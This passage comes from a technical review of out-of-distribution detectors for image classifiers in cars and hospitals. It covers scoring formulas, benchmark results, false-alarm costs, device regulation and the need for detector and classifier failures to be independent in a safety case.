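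The best method had an average AUROC of 96% on the harder outliers, compared with 81% for the runner-up. It compares an image's features with those of the training images at several depths of the network. Much of its success seems to come from recognising the scanner. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. A hospital that always uses the same scanner faces this harder case, because a patient with a disease the system was not trained on is scanned on the usual machine. The method also used examples of outliers to set its weights, and a hospital may not have such examples.

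*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 96.0% for detecting pathology slides outside a lung-cancer model's scope. The same caution applies here, because such slides can differ from in-scope ones in tissue, scanner and patient group at once.

### A test on a hospital's own scans

Most benchmarks take their outliers from separate collections. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) instead used routine scans from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where a network that outlines the liver was already in use. They tried to detect bad outlines, whatever the cause. An unusual scan with a good outline does no harm, so this goal is close to what Ferreira and colleagues want from a monitor in a car.

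Their best method uses five versions of the network, each trained on a different portion of the data. All five outline the liver, and for every pair of outlines the software measures how much of the two surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of each other. The score is 1 minus the average agreement, so it rises as the outlines diverge.

Three readers judged the outlines on 400 scans and found 13 failures, often in livers with an enlarged left lobe, cysts or widespread tumours. MSP caught 7 of the 13 and wrongly flagged about 20% of the good outlines. The new method caught all 13 and wrongly flagged 12%, or about 46 scans. On 100 scans from outside hospitals, it caught all five failures, with about 22 false alarms.

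Thirteen failures are too few to establish that the method catches every failure, because a method that misses one in ten would catch all 13 about a quarter of the time. The study was also retrospective, so it did not test whether staff would respond well to the alarms. The researchers needed another 400 scans to choose the threshold. A radiologist had found 52 failures on those scans by hand. Bennett and colleagues warn that hospitals may have to repeat this work whenever the network changes.

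Hospitals may have few such alarms in routine use so far. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that most of their AI projects had not reached full live use. The most common monitoring method was to manually compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports afterwards. This can reveal a pattern of errors, but it happens too late to stop the software from giving a wrong result.

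### What false alarms cost

Suppose a hospital puts 1,000 scans through a detector and 2% of them are true outliers. If the detector catches 90% of the outliers and wrongly rejects 5% of the normal scans, the result is:

- 18 of the 20 outliers rejected, and 2 accepted
- 49 of the 980 normal scans rejected, and 931 accepted

Staff get 67 rejected scans, and 49 of them (73%) are false alarms. If a doctor needs five minutes for each scan, the rejections take about five and a half hours, including about four hours spent on false alarms.

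The balance depends heavily on how common outliers are. With 1,000 scans, a share of outliers π, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the detector makes 1,000πd correct rejections and 1,000(1 − π)f false ones. The table applies this to the hospital above, to a clinic where one case in five is an outlier, and to a detector with the error rates of Google's best skin system:

| Share of outliers | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Outliers caught | False alarms | False share of rejections |
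|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 2% | 95% | 61.4% | 19 | 602 | 97% |

Engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1.8%, without losing any detections, for even half of the rejections in the first hospital to be correct.

False alarms matter less where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, because a rejection only removes the computer's help. Clinics adopt autonomous screening largely because they have no specialist on site, so there each of the 49 patients might need an appointment elsewhere. Retaking the image also has drawbacks. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* links high rejection rates for chest X-rays to delays, higher costs and additional radiation. A retake also won't help if the disease is missing from the training data.

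Staff who find that three out of four rejected scans are normal may also begin to check them less carefully and so overlook the 18 that matter. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a related problem with the diagnostic software itself, whose inaccurate results force users to verify every output and add to their mental workload.

Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a retinopathy system on 193 patients. It flagged 17 for referral, including both patients with serious disease, but the other 15 were false alarms. These were errors of diagnosis, not of outlier detection, but in both tasks false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the target is rare.

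### What device rules ask of manufacturers

Regulators deal with unsuitable inputs largely by restricting how clinics may use a device. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA record, clinics may use the device only for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with photographs from the Topcon NW400 camera. Clinics that follow the camera restriction avoid the problem of unfamiliar cameras.

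The binding US rule for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires manufacturers to test a device under expected conditions of use and measure how its results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also train users to take good images and warn them about anything that affects image quality. The rule requires a warning against using the device to screen for diseases beyond its indicated uses, but it does not specifically require the software to recognise such diseases and withhold a result. An August 2025 rule for a device that measures iron in the liver requires the labelling to include instructions for checking images before processing, according to eCFR.

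Broader US guidance is less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is a nonbinding draft that recommends what manufacturers should submit for review and how they should manage AI devices throughout their life, including after sale. The FDA has since put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics.

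The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also relies heavily on a device's intended purpose. Manufacturers must state what the device is for, which patients it suits and when not to use it, and they must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Feeding the software a scan from an unsupported machine could well count as such misuse. The manufacturer decides whether to control that risk with an outlier detector, a quality check or a warning in the instructions, although the regulation gives safe design priority over warnings.

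## How the outlier score is computed and what it borrows from the classifier

Common outlier detectors calculate their score from numbers that the trained classifier has already produced. Engineers call these detectors post-hoc methods because they can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it.

### Where a detector takes its reading

The classifier's early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures in the image, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The second-to-last layer outputs the features, f(x), which might be a list of 512 numbers. The last layer turns these features into logits, which are then converted into probabilities.

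A detector can compute its score at any of these points. MSP uses the probabilities, the energy score uses the logits, and Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance use the features. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, also describe a monitor that records which neurons in a layer switch on for each training image. It rejects a new image if the on-off pattern differs too much from every recorded one.

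Each stage depends only on the one before it, so information lost at one stage can't be recovered later. If an aeroplane and a horse produce the same features, they also get the same logits and probabilities, and any score calculated from these numbers alone will be the same for both.

We can compare the scores using two invented images for the cat, dog and horse classifier. The first is the aeroplane from earlier, with logits of 1.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 4.0 for horse. The second is a horse that looks a little like a large dog, with logits of 0, 7.0 and 9.0. The aeroplane has an MSP of 93% and the horse has 88%, so MSP ranks the aeroplane as more familiar than the horse.

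### Energy and ODIN

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

A higher energy means the image is less familiar to the classifier. The aeroplane's energy is −4.08 and the horse's is −9.13, so the energy score correctly ranks the aeroplane as less familiar. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits because it divides by the sum inside the brackets, while energy keeps it. Subtracting 5 from each of the aeroplane's logits leaves its MSP at 93% but raises its energy to 0.92.

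The logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The two images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate.

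Switching from MSP to energy cut the share of outliers that the detector accepted from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six outlier sets. Liu and colleagues claim that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an image is under the training distribution. That seems too strong, because the ordinary training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. Nothing in the loss therefore directly sets the level of the energy.

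ODIN, an older method by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps softmax but changes both the formula and the image. It divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Then it changes each pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability, and runs the altered image x̃ through the network:

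x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_k p_k(x; T))

S(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x̃; T)

The symbol ∇_x stands for the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. Temperature alone corrects the order of the two invented images. With T at 10, the top probability is 41% for the aeroplane and 45% for the horse. A high temperature weakens the exponential, so the score depends mainly on how far the largest logit stands above the average logit. That lead is 2.2 for the aeroplane and 3.7 for the horse. The pixel changes help because they tend to raise the top probability more for inliers than for outliers. (An evasion attack can use the same calculation to lower the probability of the correct label.)

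On one CIFAR-10 network, ODIN cut the share of accepted outliers from 34.7% to 4.3% when the outliers were cropped ImageNet photographs. On another network with the same outliers, the share fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each outlier set. They found that the choice of outliers for this tuning made little difference, but a carmaker can't collect samples of objects it hasn't anticipated.

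### Distances between features

Feature-based detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training features normally vary. The engineer runs all the training images through the classifier, averages the features of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and calculates one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. This matrix records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

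S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An image 3 units from the nearest mean scores 9 if the difference is along the first feature, but only 1 if it is along the second, because the training images often vary by that much along the second feature.

The formula works best if the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this and found that they did not. Their alternative keeps the features of every training image and makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It first scales each feature vector to length 1:

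u(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

S(x) = ‖u(x) − u_(k)‖

Here u_(k) is the kth closest of the stored training vectors. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10, so a few odd training images near an outlier would not be enough to make it look familiar. The method performed poorly without the scaling. The same approach can locate unknown objects on a road. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) takes features for each part of the picture from a network that labels street scenes and averages the distances to the k nearest stored features.

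Sun and colleagues compared all five scores on a single CIFAR-10 network, averaged over five outlier sets:

| Score | AUROC | Outliers accepted when 95% of inliers pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 93.0% | 38.4% |
| Energy | 93.1% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 94.6% | 29.2% |

Performance varied widely across the outlier datasets in these averages. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 97.8% on house numbers but only 69.6% on photographs of places. These outliers were also fairly easy to detect. When Sun and colleagues took outliers from CIFAR-100, whose classes are similar kinds of object, nearest-neighbour distance accepted 39% of them, even with a network trained to give more compact features.

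### Training the classifier to be unsure

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. The developer collects images that belong to none of its classes and trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when it sees them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* introduced the method with this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = mean over inliers of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [−(log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) / K]

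The inlier term is the ordinary training loss, where y is the correct label. The outlier term is smallest when every label gets a probability of 1/K. For the aeroplane, with probabilities of 4.6%, 2.8% and 92.6%, the outlier term is 2.24. If the classifier gave each label one third, the term would fall to 1.10, its minimum for three classes. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count, and the original experiments used 0.5 for images. After this training, the detector still uses MSP as its score.

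Exposure to a broad collection of web photographs raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. For a classifier with 200 ImageNet classes, it rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. The test outliers came from other collections, and some were quite different from the outliers used in training. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to ordinary photographs got better at rejecting emojis. Images distorted with noise did not work as training outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

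Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with outlier exposure and one without. Exposure improved detection for most new classes but not for handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under new conditions. A car's vision system trained this way might therefore become better at detecting a sofa but worse at recognising a pedestrian in fog. The developer must also collect and check another set of images.

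### Detectors with their own weights

An autoencoder, such as the one in SMIRK, learns its own weights and does not need the classifier's features or labels. But a network that rebuilds familiar images well may also rebuild unfamiliar ones well. Li and colleagues saw this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise added to images. Although trained only on ImageNet, the model often restored close-up photographs of textures accurately too. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that an image is familiar.

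Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, p(x), and use S(x) = −log p(x) as the score. This score can fail badly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 9.1% for a diffusion model's estimate of p(x), with CIFAR-10 images as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers. This means that the model gave the house number a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 image in about 91% of pairs. The best of the newer diffusion-based scores had an average AUROC of about 90% across six tests, but they reached only about 60% when the inliers came from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from CIFAR-100.

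Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the models' sensitivity to fine pixel patterns rather than objects. They also note that even a perfect density model can give unhelpful scores. Suppose half the training images are dogs, spread over 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, spread over ten. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate each dog breed as 100 times less probable than any cat breed. If the aim is to detect other animals, the dogs' outlier scores are misleadingly high.

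The best recent results come from foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge collections of images. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned these features without labels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2's features, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the inliers. On four standard outlier sets, DINOv2 accepted an average of 29% of the outliers, compared with 54% for a model trained on images with captions. Further training on the inlier classes made DINOv2 worse on three of the four sets. This suggests that narrowing a general network to the classifier's task can remove features the detector needs.

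Barkley and colleagues did the same kind of test with DINOv3 and a simpler Mahalanobis distance that uses one mean for all the inliers and needs no labels. They also tried a more elaborate score based on a small diffusion model:

| Inliers and outliers | Mahalanobis, smallest DINOv3 | Mahalanobis, largest DINOv3 | Diffusion-based score, largest DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
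| ImageNet, 200 classes, and SSB-hard | 71.4% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, and NINCO | 70.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The figures are AUROCs, and "largest" means the largest of the three versions tested. SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of outliers that resemble ImageNet classes. A bigger network helped far more than a more sophisticated score, which suggests that feature quality matters most.

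### What each kind of detector shares with the classifier

| Kind of detector | Weights | Features | Training data | Labels | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy, ODIN | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance in the classifier's features | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Outlier exposure | shared | shared | shared, plus known outliers | shared | shared |
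| Separate autoencoder | own | own | usually shared | not used | shared |
| Separate density model | own | own | usually shared | not used | shared |
| Separate foundation model with a distance score | own | own | own, plus the classifier's images as a reference | not needed | shared |
| Lidar check | own or none | own | own or none | own or none | not shared |

The post-hoc scores in the top two rows are computed entirely from the classifier's own outputs or features. The nearest-neighbour formula does not use labels, but it measures distance between features that the classifier learned using labels. The feature-distance methods also use the training images twice, first to train the network and then as the reference for what is familiar.

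Some designs don't fit a single row of the table. Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that rebuilds the image and measures the error. According to Cheng and colleagues, it rebuilds the image from the classifier's features, so it is less separate from the classifier than SMIRK's detector is. A foundation model counts as separate only if the classifier isn't built on top of it. Barkley and colleagues recommend running the detector on the same frozen model that does the main task, because this saves time and memory. The detector then shares most of its weights with the system it monitors.

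Every image-based detector also shares the classifier's camera, so a smeared lens affects both, whatever weights they use. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a lidar check that avoids this. The check finds the edges of the road and compares them with the road that the vision network has marked, but it does not produce an outlier score.

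### The case that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem. An outlier detector should establish whether an image comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits or probabilities instead measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, and feature distances measure how unusual the features are. Both often correlate with whether an image is an outlier, but neither establishes it.

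In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) labelled 95% of test images correctly. But Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. To separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, the network could rely on fur, legs and ears, which dogs also have. It never had to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats.

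Larger classifiers learn more features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate inliers from outliers, using labeled features from both. No real detector gets this information, so they treat the result as a stand-in for the best that any feature-based score could do. This linear classifier still couldn't cleanly separate the harder outliers from the inliers. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC stayed below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

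That word is too strong, because a linear probe can draw only a flat boundary between the two groups. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can follow curved boundaries, so a detector that uses them could in principle beat the probe. The test does show that the information is hard to extract, even with the correct labels.

The detector can also fail to use helpful information that the features contain. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to select the most informative combinations of features, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't know which features to keep without knowing which outliers will turn up.

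Scores based on the label also have trouble with ordinary images, because many are ambiguous. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects with different labels, and a good classifier should be unsure which to choose. When the inliers were photographs of this kind, the logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, pictures of striped textures match no ImageNet class, but the networks labelled them as confidently as familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

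The obvious remedies also have limits. Combining several networks, or otherwise estimating the uncertainty in a network's weights, becomes less useful as the training set grows, because more data makes the networks' outputs more alike, including on outliers. Adding an "unseen" class works when the training outliers resemble those that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice.

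### What defenders can reply

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nearest-neighbour distance can lead to the same rejections as the best possible rule. However, their proof applies to distances within the feature space. If the aeroplane, cat and truck classifier gives dogs and cats the same features, even the best possible rule for those features can't separate them.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) examines a form of outlier exposure that trains a detector to give low energy to inliers and high energy to known outliers. It proves that perfect training would give a score equivalent to the probability that an image is an inlier rather than one of the training outliers. Such a detector estimates the quantity Li and colleagues want, but only for the outliers in its training set. Whether the estimate holds for a sofa on a motorway depends on how well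 that set covers such objects.

Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far below chance. The test counted memos as outliers, but they were in both the network's training data and the reference data that defined what was familiar. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

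Correcting the error did not remove the larger problem, though. In 19 clean tests on images, documents and text, a probe given the correct answers reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without outlier data matched it. Balachandran says the finding complements the critique by Li and colleagues. It fits their point about unused features particularly well, since the network's responses contained the signal but the detectors failed to find it.

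The most convincing reply is to take the features from a different network. The dog experiment fails because a three-class classifier can do its task without the features that separate dogs from cats, but a foundation model trained on a wide range of images probably has them. The results with DINOv3 support this, and Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. But they also report that some networks improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD after training on a larger ImageNet collection that includes the same kinds of images. A foundation model may likewise do well partly because its training data included things that the benchmark counts as new.

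Better features reduce the error, but an AUROC of 86.5% on SSB-hard means that the detector still misranks about one in seven pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. The critique applies most strongly to the classifiers that this layer often has to protect. A road-scene network with 19 classes, or a medical classifier that only separates diseased from healthy, is unlikely to learn features for anything else, so a score based on its own features or logits is a poor way to detect new objects and diseases. A separate foundation model is more promising, but Barkley and colleagues tested theirs on everyday photographs, and its features may be less useful for CT scans or microscope slides.

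## Why the safety case needs the detector and the classifier to fail independently

A safety case for a vision system needs an estimate of how often outliers will lead to harm. For that to happen, the system must meet an outlier, the classifier must give an output that would cause harm, and the detector must fail to reject it. The probability of all three together is

P(hazard) = P(outlier) × P(harmful output | outlier) × P(miss | outlier and harmful output)

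where the vertical bar means "given". This equation always holds, however closely the classifier and the detector are related. The second factor is there because many wrong labels do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a tree for a street lamp, which might not change what the car does.

The third factor, the detector's miss rate on outliers that would produce a harmful output, is the hardest to find because the developer has to know which outliers those are. Benchmarks usually report only the average miss rate over all outliers. The two rates are equal only if the detector misses harmful and harmless cases equally often, so an engineer who uses the average is assuming that, among outliers, the classifier and the detector fail independently.

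Suppose that one object in 1,000 is an outlier, that 40% of outliers lead to a harmful output, and that the detector missed 5% of outliers on a benchmark. The estimated hazard rate is 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector actually misses 30% of just those outliers that the classifier gets harmfully wrong, the rate is 12 in 100,000, six times worse. For a million objects, the numbers are:

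| | Harmful output | Harmless output | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Misses if the detector misses 5% of both kinds | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Misses if it misses 30% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest | 120 | 30 | 150 |

In the last row, the detector misses 15% of all outliers, so the 5% must come from a benchmark with outliers that are easier to detect than those on the road. The higher miss rate alone makes the hazard three times the estimate. The detector also misses outliers more often when the classifier's output is harmful, which doubles the hazard to six times the estimate.

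If the detector missed an average of 5% of outliers on the road, there would be only 50 misses. Even if the classifier's output were harmful in all 50 cases, the hazard rate would be 5 in 100,000. The hazard rate can't exceed P(outlier) × P(miss | outlier). An engineer can use this upper limit without assuming independence, but only after testing the detector on outliers representative of those on the road.

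Dependence can raise the rate to that limit. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of them got a top probability above 0.95. Suppose that some software acts only on labels with a probability above 0.95, and that an MSP detector uses the same cut-off. The detector then misses about 40% of the clothing pictures, including every one that the software would act on.

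### Common-cause failure and the standards

In safety engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

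Even a small shared cause can make two redundant channels fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Safety of machinery*, a 2026 technical report from the standards body ISO on machine controls, lists a common cause factor among the parameters for calculating failure probabilities. In the usual model, this factor (β) is the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channel. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. Both would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent, but about 21 times in a million if β were 2%, with the shared cause accounting for about 20 of those.

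The ISO 26262 standard covers the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split a strict requirement between two redundant elements and build each to a lower level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the elements must be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both elements must be built to the original level.

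Part 9 of the standard, published by ISO (2018), therefore includes an analysis of dependent failures. According to Embitel's *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, engineers must look for both cascading failures, in which one element makes another fail, and common causes to show independence. Freedom from interference is a weaker property that concerns only cascading failures. A developer could achieve it by running the detector and the classifier on separate processors, so that a crash in one can't stop the other, but a dirty lens would still affect both.

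An MSP detector would have great difficulty meeting the stricter condition, since it shares nearly everything with the classifier. Tesla's degradation monitor partly has the same problem, because it relies on the same cameras the car uses to drive.

However, ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of a system, and a classifier that labels a sofa as road may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 is meant to fill that gap, but Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, found that its first version stressed the importance of perception and gave only high-level guidance. The 2019 paper on ASIL decomposition proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to shortcomings in nominal performance. Without that extension, a developer could complete the analysis for the hardware and software and never check whether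 the classifier and the detector fail on the same pictures.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of assumed independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently, and before 1986 the method's supporters mostly assumed that they would.

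Knight and Leveson tested whether different programs for the same task fail independently. They used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

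Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

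Contact between students probably doesn't explain the joint failures, because many of them involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The students had made similar mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking for three points on a straight line.

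Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers published a reply. The researchers also cautioned that their result came from versions of one fairly small program, and that they did not know whether it would extend to others. It is still strong evidence against assuming independence, since the versions had different authors and shared no code.

One of their possible explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. The same could be true of images, and then even a detector with its own weights would not fail independently. Suppose that 90% of outliers appear in clear weather and 10% in fog, with these invented error rates:

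| | Harmful outputs | Detector misses | Both, if independent within each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Fog | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| All outliers | 26% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

Multiplying the overall failure rates of the classifier and the detector predicts that both fail together 1.8% of the time, but the true rate is 4.4%, about two and a half times higher. Their failures are independent within each weather condition, clear or foggy, but dependent overall because fog makes both more likely to fail.

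### Do good classifiers make good detectors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, compared how well networks classify familiar classes with how well they detect new ones. On small benchmarks, where they trained networks on some classes and used others as outliers, accuracy on the familiar classes and AUROC on the new ones had a correlation of 0.95. Among a wide range of ImageNet networks, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes that resembled familiar ones and 0.63 for those that were easier to detect. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

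They explain this through calibration. When a classifier is well calibrated, the labels it gives 80% probability, for example, are correct 80% of the time. They argue that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low probabilities should be a better sign of a new class. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because calibration on familiar classes doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities for anything else.

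Work on the classifier also improves the detector, which is encouraging for a developer. But whatever harms the classifier may harm the detector too, which is a concern for a safety case. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reduced the amount of training data and found that accuracy and outlier detection both got worse, especially for outliers that resembled the familiar classes. Too little training data was what engineers call a common cause, a single problem that degraded both components.

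However, these results compare average performance across many networks, while the hazard formula concerns individual images in one system, so they do not measure the formula's third factor. Better networks could have better detectors even if, within each system, the detector's misses were unrelated to whether the classifier's output was harmful.

Later work also found that the correlation does not always hold. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Over the whole range, the correlation was close to zero. Some techniques that raise accuracy also compress the network's features, which increases the overlap between inliers and outliers. Krumpl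 and colleagues add that Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, had already reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

A detector can depend on the classifier even when its performance correlates only weakly with the classifier's accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found that the combination of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. When they left out the hardest outliers, the share rose to 33%. A team that retrains its classifier could therefore improve its accuracy and unknowingly make the detector worse, even if the detector's code stays the same. The study used only one main architecture, so the exact percentages may not apply to other architectures.

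### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

The hazard formula so far covers only outliers, but a classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the classifier's errors it catches, whatever kind of image caused them. If we count only the harmful errors, the hazard rate becomes

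P(hazard) = P(harmful output) × P(miss | harmful output)

Here the developer measures the detector's miss rate directly on the harmful outputs, so they don't need to substitute an average miss rate or assume that the detector and classifier fail independently.

Guérin and colleagues also think that the boundary between inliers and outliers is too vague to test against. As they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It isn't clear at which step the images become outliers. If a detector rejected every image from the 80% step onwards, it would discard many correct labels, because the classifier still labels four out of five images correctly at that step.

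They then simulated a perfect outlier detector, which rejects every outlier and accepts every inlier, and counted the classifier errors it would catch. In 18 tests where the outliers came from new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on inliers. It did worse when the outliers were altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred pictures or evasion attacks.

The 7% figure overstates the detector's benefit, because these tests contain far more outliers than most systems would encounter. If a classifier is 93.7% accurate and sees one new object for every 1,000 familiar ones, it makes 63 errors on the familiar objects and one on the new object, so a perfect outlier detector would catch one of the 64 errors.

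The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 tests and got different rankings for outliers and for errors. Krumpl and colleagues provide a clear example, using three detectors on ImageNet classifiers. GRAM, one of the three, compares statistics from several layers of the network with those of the training images. The figures are AUROCs:

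| Detector | Outliers against correctly labelled inliers | Outliers against mislabelled inliers | Wrong against correct labels on inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM is the best of the three at separating outliers from mislabelled inliers, but it is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. MSP is much better at finding those mistakes, but a developer who considered only the middle column would reject it.

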